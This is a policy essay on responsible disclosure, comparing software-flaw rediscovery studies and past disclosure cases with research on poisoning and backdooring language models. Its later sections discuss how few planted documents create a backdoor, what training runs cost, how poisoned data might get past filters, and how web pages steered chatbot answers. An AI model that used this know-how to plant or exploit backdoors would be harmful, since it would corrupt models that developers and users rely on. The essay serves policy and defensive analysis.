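Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), considered a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the maker releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement, and they attack everyone who is slow to install the patch. Call the harm from these attacks *C*pub. If the researcher stays quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it does no harm. But if an attacker finds it, there is a period of secret attacks, with harm *C*priv, and then the same public attacks once somebody notices. If *p* is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it does less harm than silence only when

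*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as the public ones, reporting is worthwhile only when *p* is above 80%.

Rescorla thought the real figure might be close to zero. He assumed that people find flaws in random order, so two people would often find the same one only if a program had few flaws left. His data, from a US government catalogue, gave little sign that programs were running out of flaws. Even on the reading most favourable to reporting, people would take about two and a half years to find half of the flaws. A critic on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

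Andy Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), looked for actual cases of people independently finding the same software flaw. Microsoft's security bulletins credit the people who report flaws, sometimes several for the same flaw. Ozment used public reports and emails to check which of them had worked independently. Of 182 credited flaws from 2002 to 2004, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. Microsoft received three reports of one flaw in about two months. The true rate was probably higher, because people rarely report a flaw that already has a patch, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

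Ozment showed that rediscovery was too common to ignore, but a rate of 7.7% is far below 80%. At 7.7%, Rescorla's formula favours reporting only if secret attacks do at least 12 times as much harm as public ones. Rescorla's estimate of that harm is easier to criticise. He cited a claim that secret attacks usually come to light within about a month, but Bilge and Dumitras later found that such attacks lasted 312 days on average. However, most of the attacks they found had reached very few computers.

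### A private stockpile and four public records

Both papers relied on reported flaws. Governments and their suppliers also keep flaws for their own use, and outsiders rarely see these. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) got access to 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. Exploits stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and a quarter of them for more than 9.5 years.

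Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure from the records of four widely used products. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two independent parties had reported it, which was true of 340 of 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phones. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but OpenSSL's records were poor. For example, those records list only one finder for the Heartbleed flaw, which two teams found within days of each other.

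These are corrected figures. The first version, which Schneier (2017) summarised in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year. It also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected each year might be due to rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted that they had wrongly counted duplicate reports from Google's own testing software and repeat reports from the same person, and that they had no good basis for the claim about the government.

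The gap between the two studies has several likely causes. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different techniques. They also compared one skilled group with everybody else, while Herr and colleagues compared any two finders. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. If exploits face a constant risk of discovery and last 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% should become public each year, which is close to Herr and colleagues' figure. Ablon and Bogart's 5.76% is lower, probably because it is the median of yearly rates that varied widely and because it includes exploits that the lifespan estimate leaves out, such as those whose flaws disappeared when the maker rewrote the program.

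The last column of the table applies Rescorla's formula to each result.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate | How many times more harm secret attacks must do for reporting to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with more than one independent finder | 7.7% | 12 |
| Ablon and Bogart | Stockpiled flaws that outsiders disclosed in a typical year | 5.8% | 16 |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same, over 14 years | 40% | 1.5 |
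| Herr and colleagues | Serious flaws in four products with more than one finder | 12.7% | 7 |
| Herr and colleagues | The same, Android only | 21.9% | 4 |

The 14-year figure shows that the chance of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how long it has to stay secret. A 90-day embargo on a stockpiled flaw would probably have held, but a plan to keep it secret permanently would probably have failed.

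None of these studies observed attackers finding flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which examines Chromium and Firefox, notes that the value of a report depends on whether attackers would have exploited the flaw before another friendly finder reported it. Two friendly reports of the same flaw show that it was fairly easy to find, but not that a criminal found it.

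### When everyone searches with the same tools

Ozment's first explanation for rediscovery was that people use similar tools. In 2026 many people use the same few AI models. On a security mailing list that April, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because the next person who asks the model will get a similar answer. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on encryption at Red Hat, replied that his team was seeing several independent groups report the same flaw during the embargo. In May, Douglas Bagnall, writing about the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once.

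The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a more extreme case. Himanshu Anand, a competitive hacker, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop get goods for free, and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Someone who sorts such reports told him that once one person uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asked how many other people had found the flaw without reporting it.

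However, rediscovery was already common for some kinds of flaw. Herr and colleagues cite rates from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, of 16.9% for the most severe flaws and between 25% and 29% for the next two levels of severity. Bagnall's figure of roughly a third, which covers all valid security bugs, is not far above the higher of these rates. One flaw in Herr and colleagues' data had 11 duplicate reports, years before anyone searched with a language model. The 2026 accounts are good evidence that AI tools lead people to the same flaws, but they don't yet show how much the overall rate has risen.

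If the rediscovery rate is now a third, secret attacks need to do only twice as much harm as public ones for reporting to be worthwhile. The case for secrecy is now weaker for flaws that an AI model can find by reading a program.

### Which parts of poisoning research are easy to rediscover

Secrecy can no longer hide the general idea of poisoning. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and by 2018 researchers were publishing poisoning attacks designed to beat filters. The idea also occurs to people who don't do research. When Schneier wrote about the hot-dog hoax in February 2026, one reader pointed out that Neal Stephenson had used a similar idea in a 2008 novel, and another imagined people publishing insecure sample code for AI models to copy.

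A specific method is harder to find. The expired web addresses in image datasets are the closest thing to a test of whether attackers would find one on their own. The weakness was cheap to exploit and anyone could have noticed it, yet when Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets, they found no sign that anyone had. Attackers may have known about the weakness and seen no profit in it, but they probably didn't know about it.

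People can discover facts about how models learn only by training models and seeing what happens, not by reading code. For example, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to establish that about 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size they tried, and AI tools would not have let an attacker skip that work.

A rough estimate of the cost of the work uses the common rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training one of the smallest models in the study, with 600 million parameters, would take about 30 hours on a single chip and cost $60. Training each of the nine largest would take about 14,000 chip-hours, and all nine together would cost roughly $250,000.

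An attacker with a few hundred dollars could have noticed on small models that adding clean text did not weaken the backdoor, and could have guessed that the pattern would continue in larger ones. The study added evidence that it did, up to 13 billion parameters. A government could easily have paid for that evidence, but most hobbyists could not. An attacker could also have planted as many documents as possible without knowing how many were enough. Knowing that number would mainly help such an attacker judge whether the attempt is worth making.

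### What different attackers lack

Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers would learn anyway, and the answer depends on the kind of attacker. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs the idea, a way to get material into the training data, enough computing power to develop the attack, and a way to test it on the target. A publication is most dangerous when it supplies the only thing a capable attacker is missing.

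Almost all determined attackers have already thought of the technique. A published paper may still give people confidence that it works, as the 250-document study reportedly did for the founders of Poison Fountain.

Most outsiders lack access to the training data, so they gain most from research on how it is collected, such as the work on expired addresses and web comments. Withholding this research would be more useful than withholding another demonstration that backdoors work. But defenders can also fix weaknesses in collection most easily, so the research is a good candidate for private notice with a deadline for publication.

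Suppliers of fine-tuning data, by contrast, already have access but may not know how to get poisoned examples past a customer's filters. The method that Draganov and colleagues published, with code, could show a dishonest supplier how to do this. A supplier without a research team would be unlikely to develop the method alone, so the argument that attackers would find it anyway is weak here.

Activists and small criminal groups may be able to post text online but lack the computing power to run large experiments. Published results on how many poisoned documents it takes to attack models of different sizes let them skip those experiments. The results help a government much less, because it can afford to run the experiments itself. A government also has good reason to keep its findings secret.

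Even a government can't test attacks on a frontier developer's private training pipeline, so a developer that published which planted documents had passed its filters would give attackers information they could hardly discover themselves. The case for secrecy is stronger for these results than for any others in the field. Withholding them would harm other researchers' work relatively little, because they couldn't repeat the experiment anyway.

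An employee of the developer may already have all four. Keeping attack methods secret would do little to stop that person, so the developer has to rely on controlling who can change its data and code.

### Attempts that owed nothing to research

Most of the known attempts to influence AI models needed no academic papers. In one case, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page with an invented ranking for a hot-dog contest. Google's Gemini app and AI search summaries repeated the ranking, as did ChatGPT, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

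The chatbots' response to an edit is further evidence that they had found the hoax page through live web search, although Schneier presented the hoax as an example of poisoned training data. Some of them had said the page might be a joke, so the journalist added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. One of Schneier's readers then asked another chatbot, Grok, about the contest, and its answer mentioned Schneier's post, which was less than four hours old.

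Propaganda networks do something similar on a much larger scale. The best-known is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that all ten chatbots it tested had repeated false claims from the network, and that seven had cited its articles. A chatbot that cites an article has usually found it through a search. Some of the network's pages may well have entered training data too, since crawlers can collect them, but outsiders can't check this for the big commercial models. A chatbot that repeats a false claim without a citation may also have picked it up from another site, since the same claim can appear on many.

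The clearest case of deliberately bad material reaching a training dataset is a single page from the crawler trap Nepenthes that Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb.

Someone who wants to spread a false claim can do it more easily through web search than by poisoning training data. It works within a day, the result is easy to check, and it takes no technical skill. Another of Schneier's readers, Clive Robinson, tried it with a comment he had written himself and concluded that chatbots gave more weight to text they had just retrieved than to what they had learned in training. This was one informal trial, but his conclusion would help explain why a single page could fool several chatbots. Withholding poisoning research would do almost nothing to stop people who spread false claims through web search.

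Their success doesn't show that they would also have discovered how to plant a backdoor. None of these attempts used a hidden trigger or had to survive later training, and people who can get what they want through a web page have little reason to learn how. Attackers who want a model to behave normally until they trigger the backdoor do have a reason to learn, but there is no public record of how many are trying.

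## What happened when flaws with no quick fix were published

Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from software flaws that somebody could patch. Researchers have also published a few flaws in the basic design of widely used technology, where the only complete fix was to replace it. Nobody has measured these cases as carefully, but they resemble poisoning more closely. The newest case began in November 2026, when one AI company published some discoveries about cryptography while others stayed secret.

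### Master-keyed locks

In many offices and universities, each door has its own key and one master key opens them all. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Labs, found that anyone with an ordinary key and access to its lock could make a master key. These locks let an attacker test one notch of the master key at a time. With six notches and ten possible depths for each, there are a million possible keys, but testing the notches separately takes at most 54 attempts.

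AT&T warned police forces around the US that no simple solution existed. Blaze's paper, with the full method, became public soon afterward, in early 2003. Some locksmiths protested that he was helping burglars. Others said the trade had known the trick for generations, and an instructor at the lock maker Schlage said he taught it to his students. Blaze answered that the people who bought the locks had never heard of it. The argument that attackers already know is unusually strong here, because the method had circulated among locksmiths for so long that secrecy mainly kept customers from learning about the flaw.

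No known wave of break-ins followed the paper's publication. This is weak evidence that it did no harm, since a thief with a copied master key leaves no sign of forced entry. There was no recall of the locks, but a building manager who took the paper seriously could take the most sensitive rooms off the master-key system, or buy locks whose blank keys are hard to obtain. Shevlane and Dafoe used the case as an example of a solution that spreads slowly, but the published details helped individual managers decide which doors to worry about.

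### The Mifare Classic card

People used the Mifare Classic, a contactless card made by the Dutch company NXP, to open office doors and pay fares in cities including London. Its security depended on a secret cipher. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hacker conference in Berlin that they had reconstructed the cipher, partly by photographing the chip's circuits under a microscope. They held back some of the details. By March 2008 a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen had worked out the whole cipher and could clone cards.

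The Radboud group told NXP and the Dutch government, which used the card to protect its buildings, about the flaw. A few days later the group announced that the card was broken, but withheld the method until a paper due in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the paper. The court refused in July 2008, holding that freedom of expression protected the researchers and that any damage would come from NXP's sale of a flawed chip, not from the researchers' description of it. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't settle whether publication would do more harm than good, because a transit company loses the same fare whoever is at fault.

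After the paper came out, others wrote free software to carry out the attack. By 2011 anyone with a cheap card reader could add money to a Dutch transit card, and a journalist travelled on doctored cards to prove it. Losses seem to have stayed small, partly because the operator checked cards against its central records and blocked suspicious ones. London had begun issuing cards with a better chip by about 2010, and the Dutch operator followed in 2011. Many hotels and offices kept using the old card for years.

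The seven months between the warning and the paper therefore covered only a small part of the replacement. They were still useful, because anyone about to buy a new system could choose a better card that was already on sale.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast internal memory. Another program can use these traces to work out secrets such as passwords. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that do this, together affected most of the world's computers.

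Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero told the processor makers about the flaws on 1 June 2017. During the 216-day embargo, they and a few large software and cloud companies prepared defences. Many smaller cloud companies and CERT/CC, an organisation whose job is to advise the public, learned of the flaws only when everyone else did. In its first public notice, CERT/CC advised people to replace their processors, which hardly anyone could do, and it soon changed the advice to installing updates. Leaving such an organisation out of an embargo can evidently lead to bad advice on the first day.

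The participants had planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but did so on the 3rd, because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux's public code and The Register had worked out roughly what they were for. By then two other teams had independently found Meltdown, and Paul Kocher had independently found Spectre. Processors had had these flaws for about two decades before several people discovered them within months of one another, so a low average rate of rediscovery can be a poor guide to how long a particular flaw will stay secret.

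The researchers who found Meltdown and Spectre published detailed papers, including a short demonstration program for Spectre. Operating system updates blocked Meltdown but noticeably slowed some computers. Intel's first update against Spectre made some machines restart without warning, and Intel told customers to stop installing it. Later processors blocked Meltdown and some forms of Spectre in hardware, but researchers kept finding related flaws for years. Security companies collected many samples of test code, but there is no confirmed case of criminals using the flaws to steal data, which they could do more easily by other methods.

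The participants set a publication date knowing they wouldn't have a complete fix by then. They used the time to prepare mitigations, which is usually the most an embargo on a poisoning attack could achieve.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died by 2011. That year Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each created a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December a US government advisory board asked both journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the specific mutations, the first time it had made such a request.

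The board thought the general findings would provide most of the public benefit, while the details might help someone start a pandemic. Supporters of publication replied that scientists who monitor bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. One suggested compromise was to send the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them. Officials could not find a workable way to choose those people or stop the details from spreading further, and US laws on exports and freedom of information made this harder. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September, before the board objected.

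Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay. The board then reviewed revised papers, which made clear, among other things, that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

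Nobody is known to have misused the papers, and scientists still disagree about how much they helped with monitoring. The longer-lasting change was in how the US government oversaw such research. It introduced a review policy in 2012 and paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017. Officials had found that by the time a paper reached a journal, it was very late to start considering the dangers of its results.

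### The lattice results that Anthropic published

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the two main older systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

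Anthropic had already coordinated one disclosure in this field. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and agreed the release with them, and that the scheme was publicly withdrawn 17 hours after publication. HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. It was easy to drop because it was only a candidate and no one depended on it.

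The November results concerned standards that people were already adopting. On 16 November, Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers that advises on how to disclose a break. Matishak and Martin report that the company also told the US government before publication. Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the panel's assessment came out the same day.

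The main result is a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as roughly *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. With constants left out and logarithms taken to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while an attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Doubling the size of the components would therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had expected.

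This has little practical effect on the current standards. They keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components, and in the formula the work grows much faster with the number of components than with *n*. The constants also matter a great deal. Attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best earlier attacks needed far less work than that and were already infeasible.

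Anthropic justified publishing on the grounds that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems" but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". On those facts, the decision seems fairly easy, because no attacker could use the algorithm and the people who choose standards needed to know about it. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon. An improved version might one day matter, but it would still require a large quantum computer, and publication gives cryptographers time to test the standards and develop alternatives.

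The result appeared to cast doubt on the post-quantum standards that governments wanted everyone to adopt. The panel recommended that the move continue because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised users to choose the highest security level they could support and to build systems in which they could quickly replace one scheme with another. NIST (2026) said three days later that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. Without an independent panel ready to comment on the first day, users would have had to rely on Anthropic's own assurance that its discovery was harmless.

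### The discoveries that stayed secret

Rumours that AI had broken encryption were circulating before any of this appeared. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that CIRG itself started amid these rumours. Zvi (2026) points out in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that much of the early talk was probably a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies had important results they hadn't published. But there were also real discoveries, separate from the lattice papers.

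The NSA and two other US agencies did not say what these were in their 2 December warning. A cryptographer told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning was "quite rare". Eight technology companies supported it in a two-sentence message, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which gives no further reason to hurry.

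On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. His agency had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he said questions about the secrecy were "for NSA".

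Two days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter summary of the announcement, says the companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines, restricting access to the findings, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people build new attacks. They set no public date for releasing the details.

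No official has published a full argument for the secrecy, but their remarks suggest one. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so early publication could expose those messages as well as new ones. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he called "the domain of national security". Publication might change that by showing less capable attackers how to exploit it. Defenders could act without the details because they already had better encryption. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had listed in October the older standards users should leave and their replacements.

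OpenAI seems to have wanted to avoid making some discoveries. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. He feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". This resembles the pause that flu researchers agreed to in 2012. It also conflicts with CIRG's request that AI companies help assess existing systems and report what they tried, how hard they tried and which systems resisted. A company that avoids the subject can't give cryptographers that information, and attackers with a capable model don't have to avoid it.

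### How much the secrecy achieved

The method does not appear to have leaked, but outsiders soon had a good idea of the target. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted removed that there was a non-quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do.

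Chrome's plans are consistent with this, since the browser will stop trusting certain website certificates that depend on P-256 from 15 March 2027. kjfriedo goes further in a Slovak-language headline, *Anthropic a OpenAI potvrdili slabiny eliptických kriviek*, which says the companies confirmed weaknesses in elliptic curves. This is probably overstated, because BagheeraAltered says the companies named no algorithms, and Ferris (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto*, mentions only flaws in the mathematics behind widely used cryptography.

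It is hard to give people useful advice about a secret flaw without telling attackers where to look. For example, an instruction to remove one algorithm and keep another reveals which one is flawed. Two companies had already found the weaknesses independently, and anyone else with a comparable model might do the same, especially with a hint about the target. The safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models wouldn't stop them. Secrecy therefore seems more likely to delay attackers by months than by decades.

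Soghoian's main objection to the secrecy is that it left the public with scraps of information that might be wrong. He fears a rushed switch, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, which could cost more and take important systems offline. He also complains that the cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and saw the issue as a strategic priority, not an emergency.

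Soghoian is right that officials could have said more. They could have named the affected algorithms and said whether an attack needed a quantum computer, while still withholding the method. Their guidance had already pointed experts towards elliptic curves, so naming them would have given attackers little extra help, and administrators would have known which systems to change first. Publishing the method would be much harder to justify while so many systems still depend on the old algorithms.

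He also asks whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it had, but telling a government first does create a conflict of interest, because the same agency may both protect communications and intercept them. The US has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The same conflict could arise when a researcher reports a poisoning attack to a government whose intelligence agencies want to use it.

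The warning made defenders act. BagheeraAltered reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now expect to switch their systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by the middle of 2027, years ahead of their previous schedule. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027, and Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February. According to Soghoian, NIST will soon publish an earlier timetable for abandoning the old standards. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, but Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that meeting it was optional.

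It is too early to know how many organisations will carry out these plans, or whether attackers will be ready first. But the plans are strong evidence that a warning without technical details can make defenders act quickly. This warning had two unusual advantages. It came from the NSA with the support of eight large companies, whereas Niels Ferguson was one researcher asking people to trust him, so Intel could dismiss his undisclosed flaw as theoretical. The people who heard the warning also knew exactly what to do. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and users of reputable services with automatic updates would get it without doing anything.

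### Whether anyone could move to something safer

The six decisions differ most in what users could do after the warning.

| Flaw | Told first | Delay before the method came out | Known attacks | Something safer to move to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master-keyed locks | US police forces | Short | None documented | Yes, one door at a time |
| Mifare Classic | Dutch government and NXP | 7 months | Small-scale fare fraud | Yes, newer cards |
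| Spectre and Meltdown | Processor makers | 216 days | None confirmed | Partly, in later processors |
| Bird flu papers | Journals, then a US advisory board | 4 to 6 months after the board objected | None known | No |
| Lattice results | Cryptographers and the US government | 14 days | None; the attack is far too costly | Yes, if needed, other post-quantum designs |
| Unpublished cryptographic discoveries | US government | No date set | None known | Yes, post-quantum standards |

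None of the publications led to a known disaster, but most of these attacks were hard to carry out, or criminals had easier ways to get the same result. The transit card was the exception, because free software and a cheap reader were enough to steal fares. It is also the one case with known fraud. Poisoning a frontier model is closer to exploiting Spectre in the effort it takes, at least until somebody releases a tool that automates most of the process.

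When users had something safer to switch to, whoever found the flaw could help them without publishing the method. The Radboud group did this for seven months, and the AI companies are doing it now. Something similar is possible for poisoning with swapped images, since a dataset maintainer can add hashes without knowing how an attacker would design the images. For backdoors that models learn from ordinary text, there is no safer way of training to recommend. The bird flu papers are the closest match to this case. The people monitoring the virus needed the details because they had no safer alternative to switch to, and people who build filters for training data are in much the same position.

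CIRG's advice to combine schemes offers a partial substitute. An attacker has to break two kinds of encryption in a hybrid system, and the panel wants them to rest on different mathematics so that a single discovery doesn't defeat both. A company could likewise have a second AI model check an agent's commands before they run. But if both models learned from the same web pages, they might have the same backdoor, so the second would need to be trained on substantially different data. This is harder to arrange than choosing different mathematics, because a company that buys access to two models usually can't find out how much training data they share.

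Publishing research on poisoning is less risky in one way than publishing any of the design flaws in the table. The paper on locks exposed every master-keyed lock already in use, and an attack on encryption can expose messages that people sent years ago. An outsider who reads a paper on poisoning pretraining data can't poison a model that has already finished training, only later ones, and AI developers replace their models much more often than building managers replace their locks.

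However, the risk to those later models can last a long time. An attacker can plant documents in public web archives now for future developers to collect, much as the NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted messages to decrypt later. Defenders are better placed against poisoning, because nobody can retrieve a message that a spy has already copied, while a developer that knows what to look for can still remove a planted document before the next training run.

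## Which rules would fit attacks on training

Cryptographers had a review panel ready to assess Anthropic's lattice results. Someone who discovers a poisoning attack has no such panel and must rely on rules that companies, conferences and legislators mostly wrote for other problems. These rules suit flaws in data collection fairly well, but they are much less suited to weaknesses in how models learn, because most of the rules assume that a flaw belongs to one product and that its maker can fix it.

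### Where a report can go

In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and many co-authors proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. The proposal grew out of a workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants wanted standard report forms, disclosure programmes for AI, and better ways of sharing reports.

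*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run four of these systems, and each accepts only reports of flaws in the company's own products. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher whose attack works on every company's models has to fill in a separate form for each. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53.

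Their own form, also called FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can send one report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The website doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that would be a tempting target. The form suggests recipients based on the model the reporter names. This works for a backdoor in a particular model, but a poisoning technique may affect every model trained on the web. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through shared training data.

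*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a possible solution, in which organisations subscribe to labels on reports. Meta, for example, would receive every report labelled with one of its models. For poisoning, the labels should include datasets and training methods, so that anyone who trains on Common Crawl could subscribe to reports about it. But attackers could subscribe too, as Levy pointed out about CERT/CC's paid programme in 2001. Subscribers should therefore receive only a warning, and somebody would have to check who receives the details.

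CERT/CC could do this checking. It already receives reports from FLARE-AI, and its staff review them, contact affected companies where necessary and can publish a notice. However, CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes some difficulties with AI. People in the field disagree about what to expect from disclosure, and it isn't always clear what "fixing" a flaw means. Some companies build a product around somebody else's model, which they can't easily inspect, so they might have no way to check a researcher's report that the product contains a backdoor.

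The US government has its own programme, Gold Eagle, for coordinating reports of flaws. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts think the government has promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch or mitigate first.

### What AI companies accept

Few companies tell researchers whether they want reports about poisoning. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Six policies accepted reports of data poisoning and one excluded them. More than a third of the companies had no reporting channel, though only 8% of model providers lacked one. A company may still accept a report on something its policy doesn't mention. For example, the maker of Cursor, a coding tool,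 has fixed AI flaws under a policy that doesn't mention AI.

A policy that covers poisoning may still not cover most poisoning research. A researcher who plants a backdoor in their own small model can tell a developer only that its next model might be vulnerable. That warning is hard to enter on a form that asks for the affected product and the steps to reproduce the problem.

Companies also exclude flaws they can't repair. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that model security problems are a poor fit for bug bounties because they are not separate flaws "that can be fixed directly". It is sensible not to pay for such reports, but companies shouldn't ignore them, and OpenAI does offer another channel for them. To handle reports of poisoning, the people who read that channel would need to work closely with those who collect and filter the training data.

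The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, was last updated in August 2026 and treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if a specific fix exists and is feasible, among other conditions. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days. It may also tell other developers whose systems could have the same vulnerability. For most other problems, it decides case by case, considering whether the developer could fix the problem in time and whether secrecy would make the public safer.

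This policy would probably classify swapped images in a dataset as a security vulnerability, but not a general method for planting backdoors. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves advance notice optional for the backdoor method. Notice helps developers prepare even without a fix, so a rule for poisoning should require it in both cases and treat them differently only when the deadline arrives.

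### What conferences require

Conferences have some power over researchers, who want their papers accepted. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, lists data poisoning and backdoors among the topics it welcomes. For its 2026 meeting, it expected authors to report a flaw to those responsible as soon as they found it, or to give a convincing reason for waiting. It suggested using a coordinator when a flaw affected many organisations. It also warned authors that following the practice of earlier papers was not enough to justify their choices, so a team could not defend releasing its attack code merely by citing Hu and colleagues, who released theirs.

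For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) recommends a statement on ethics but no longer requires one. Reviewers will still consider ethics and can reject a paper on those grounds.

USENIX also requires authors to share the code, data and models behind a paper, or explain why they can't. They may withhold some of this material from the public because of the risk of misuse, but USENIX asks them to show it to the reviewers in confidence if possible. Under its 2026 rules, USENIX still expected them to publish the rest. This suits poisoning research, because researchers can often separate the dangerous files from the measurements. But reviewers can't fully check a result that took months of computing. They could read the poisoned documents and the training records, but few would spend roughly $250,000 to repeat the largest runs of the 250-document study.

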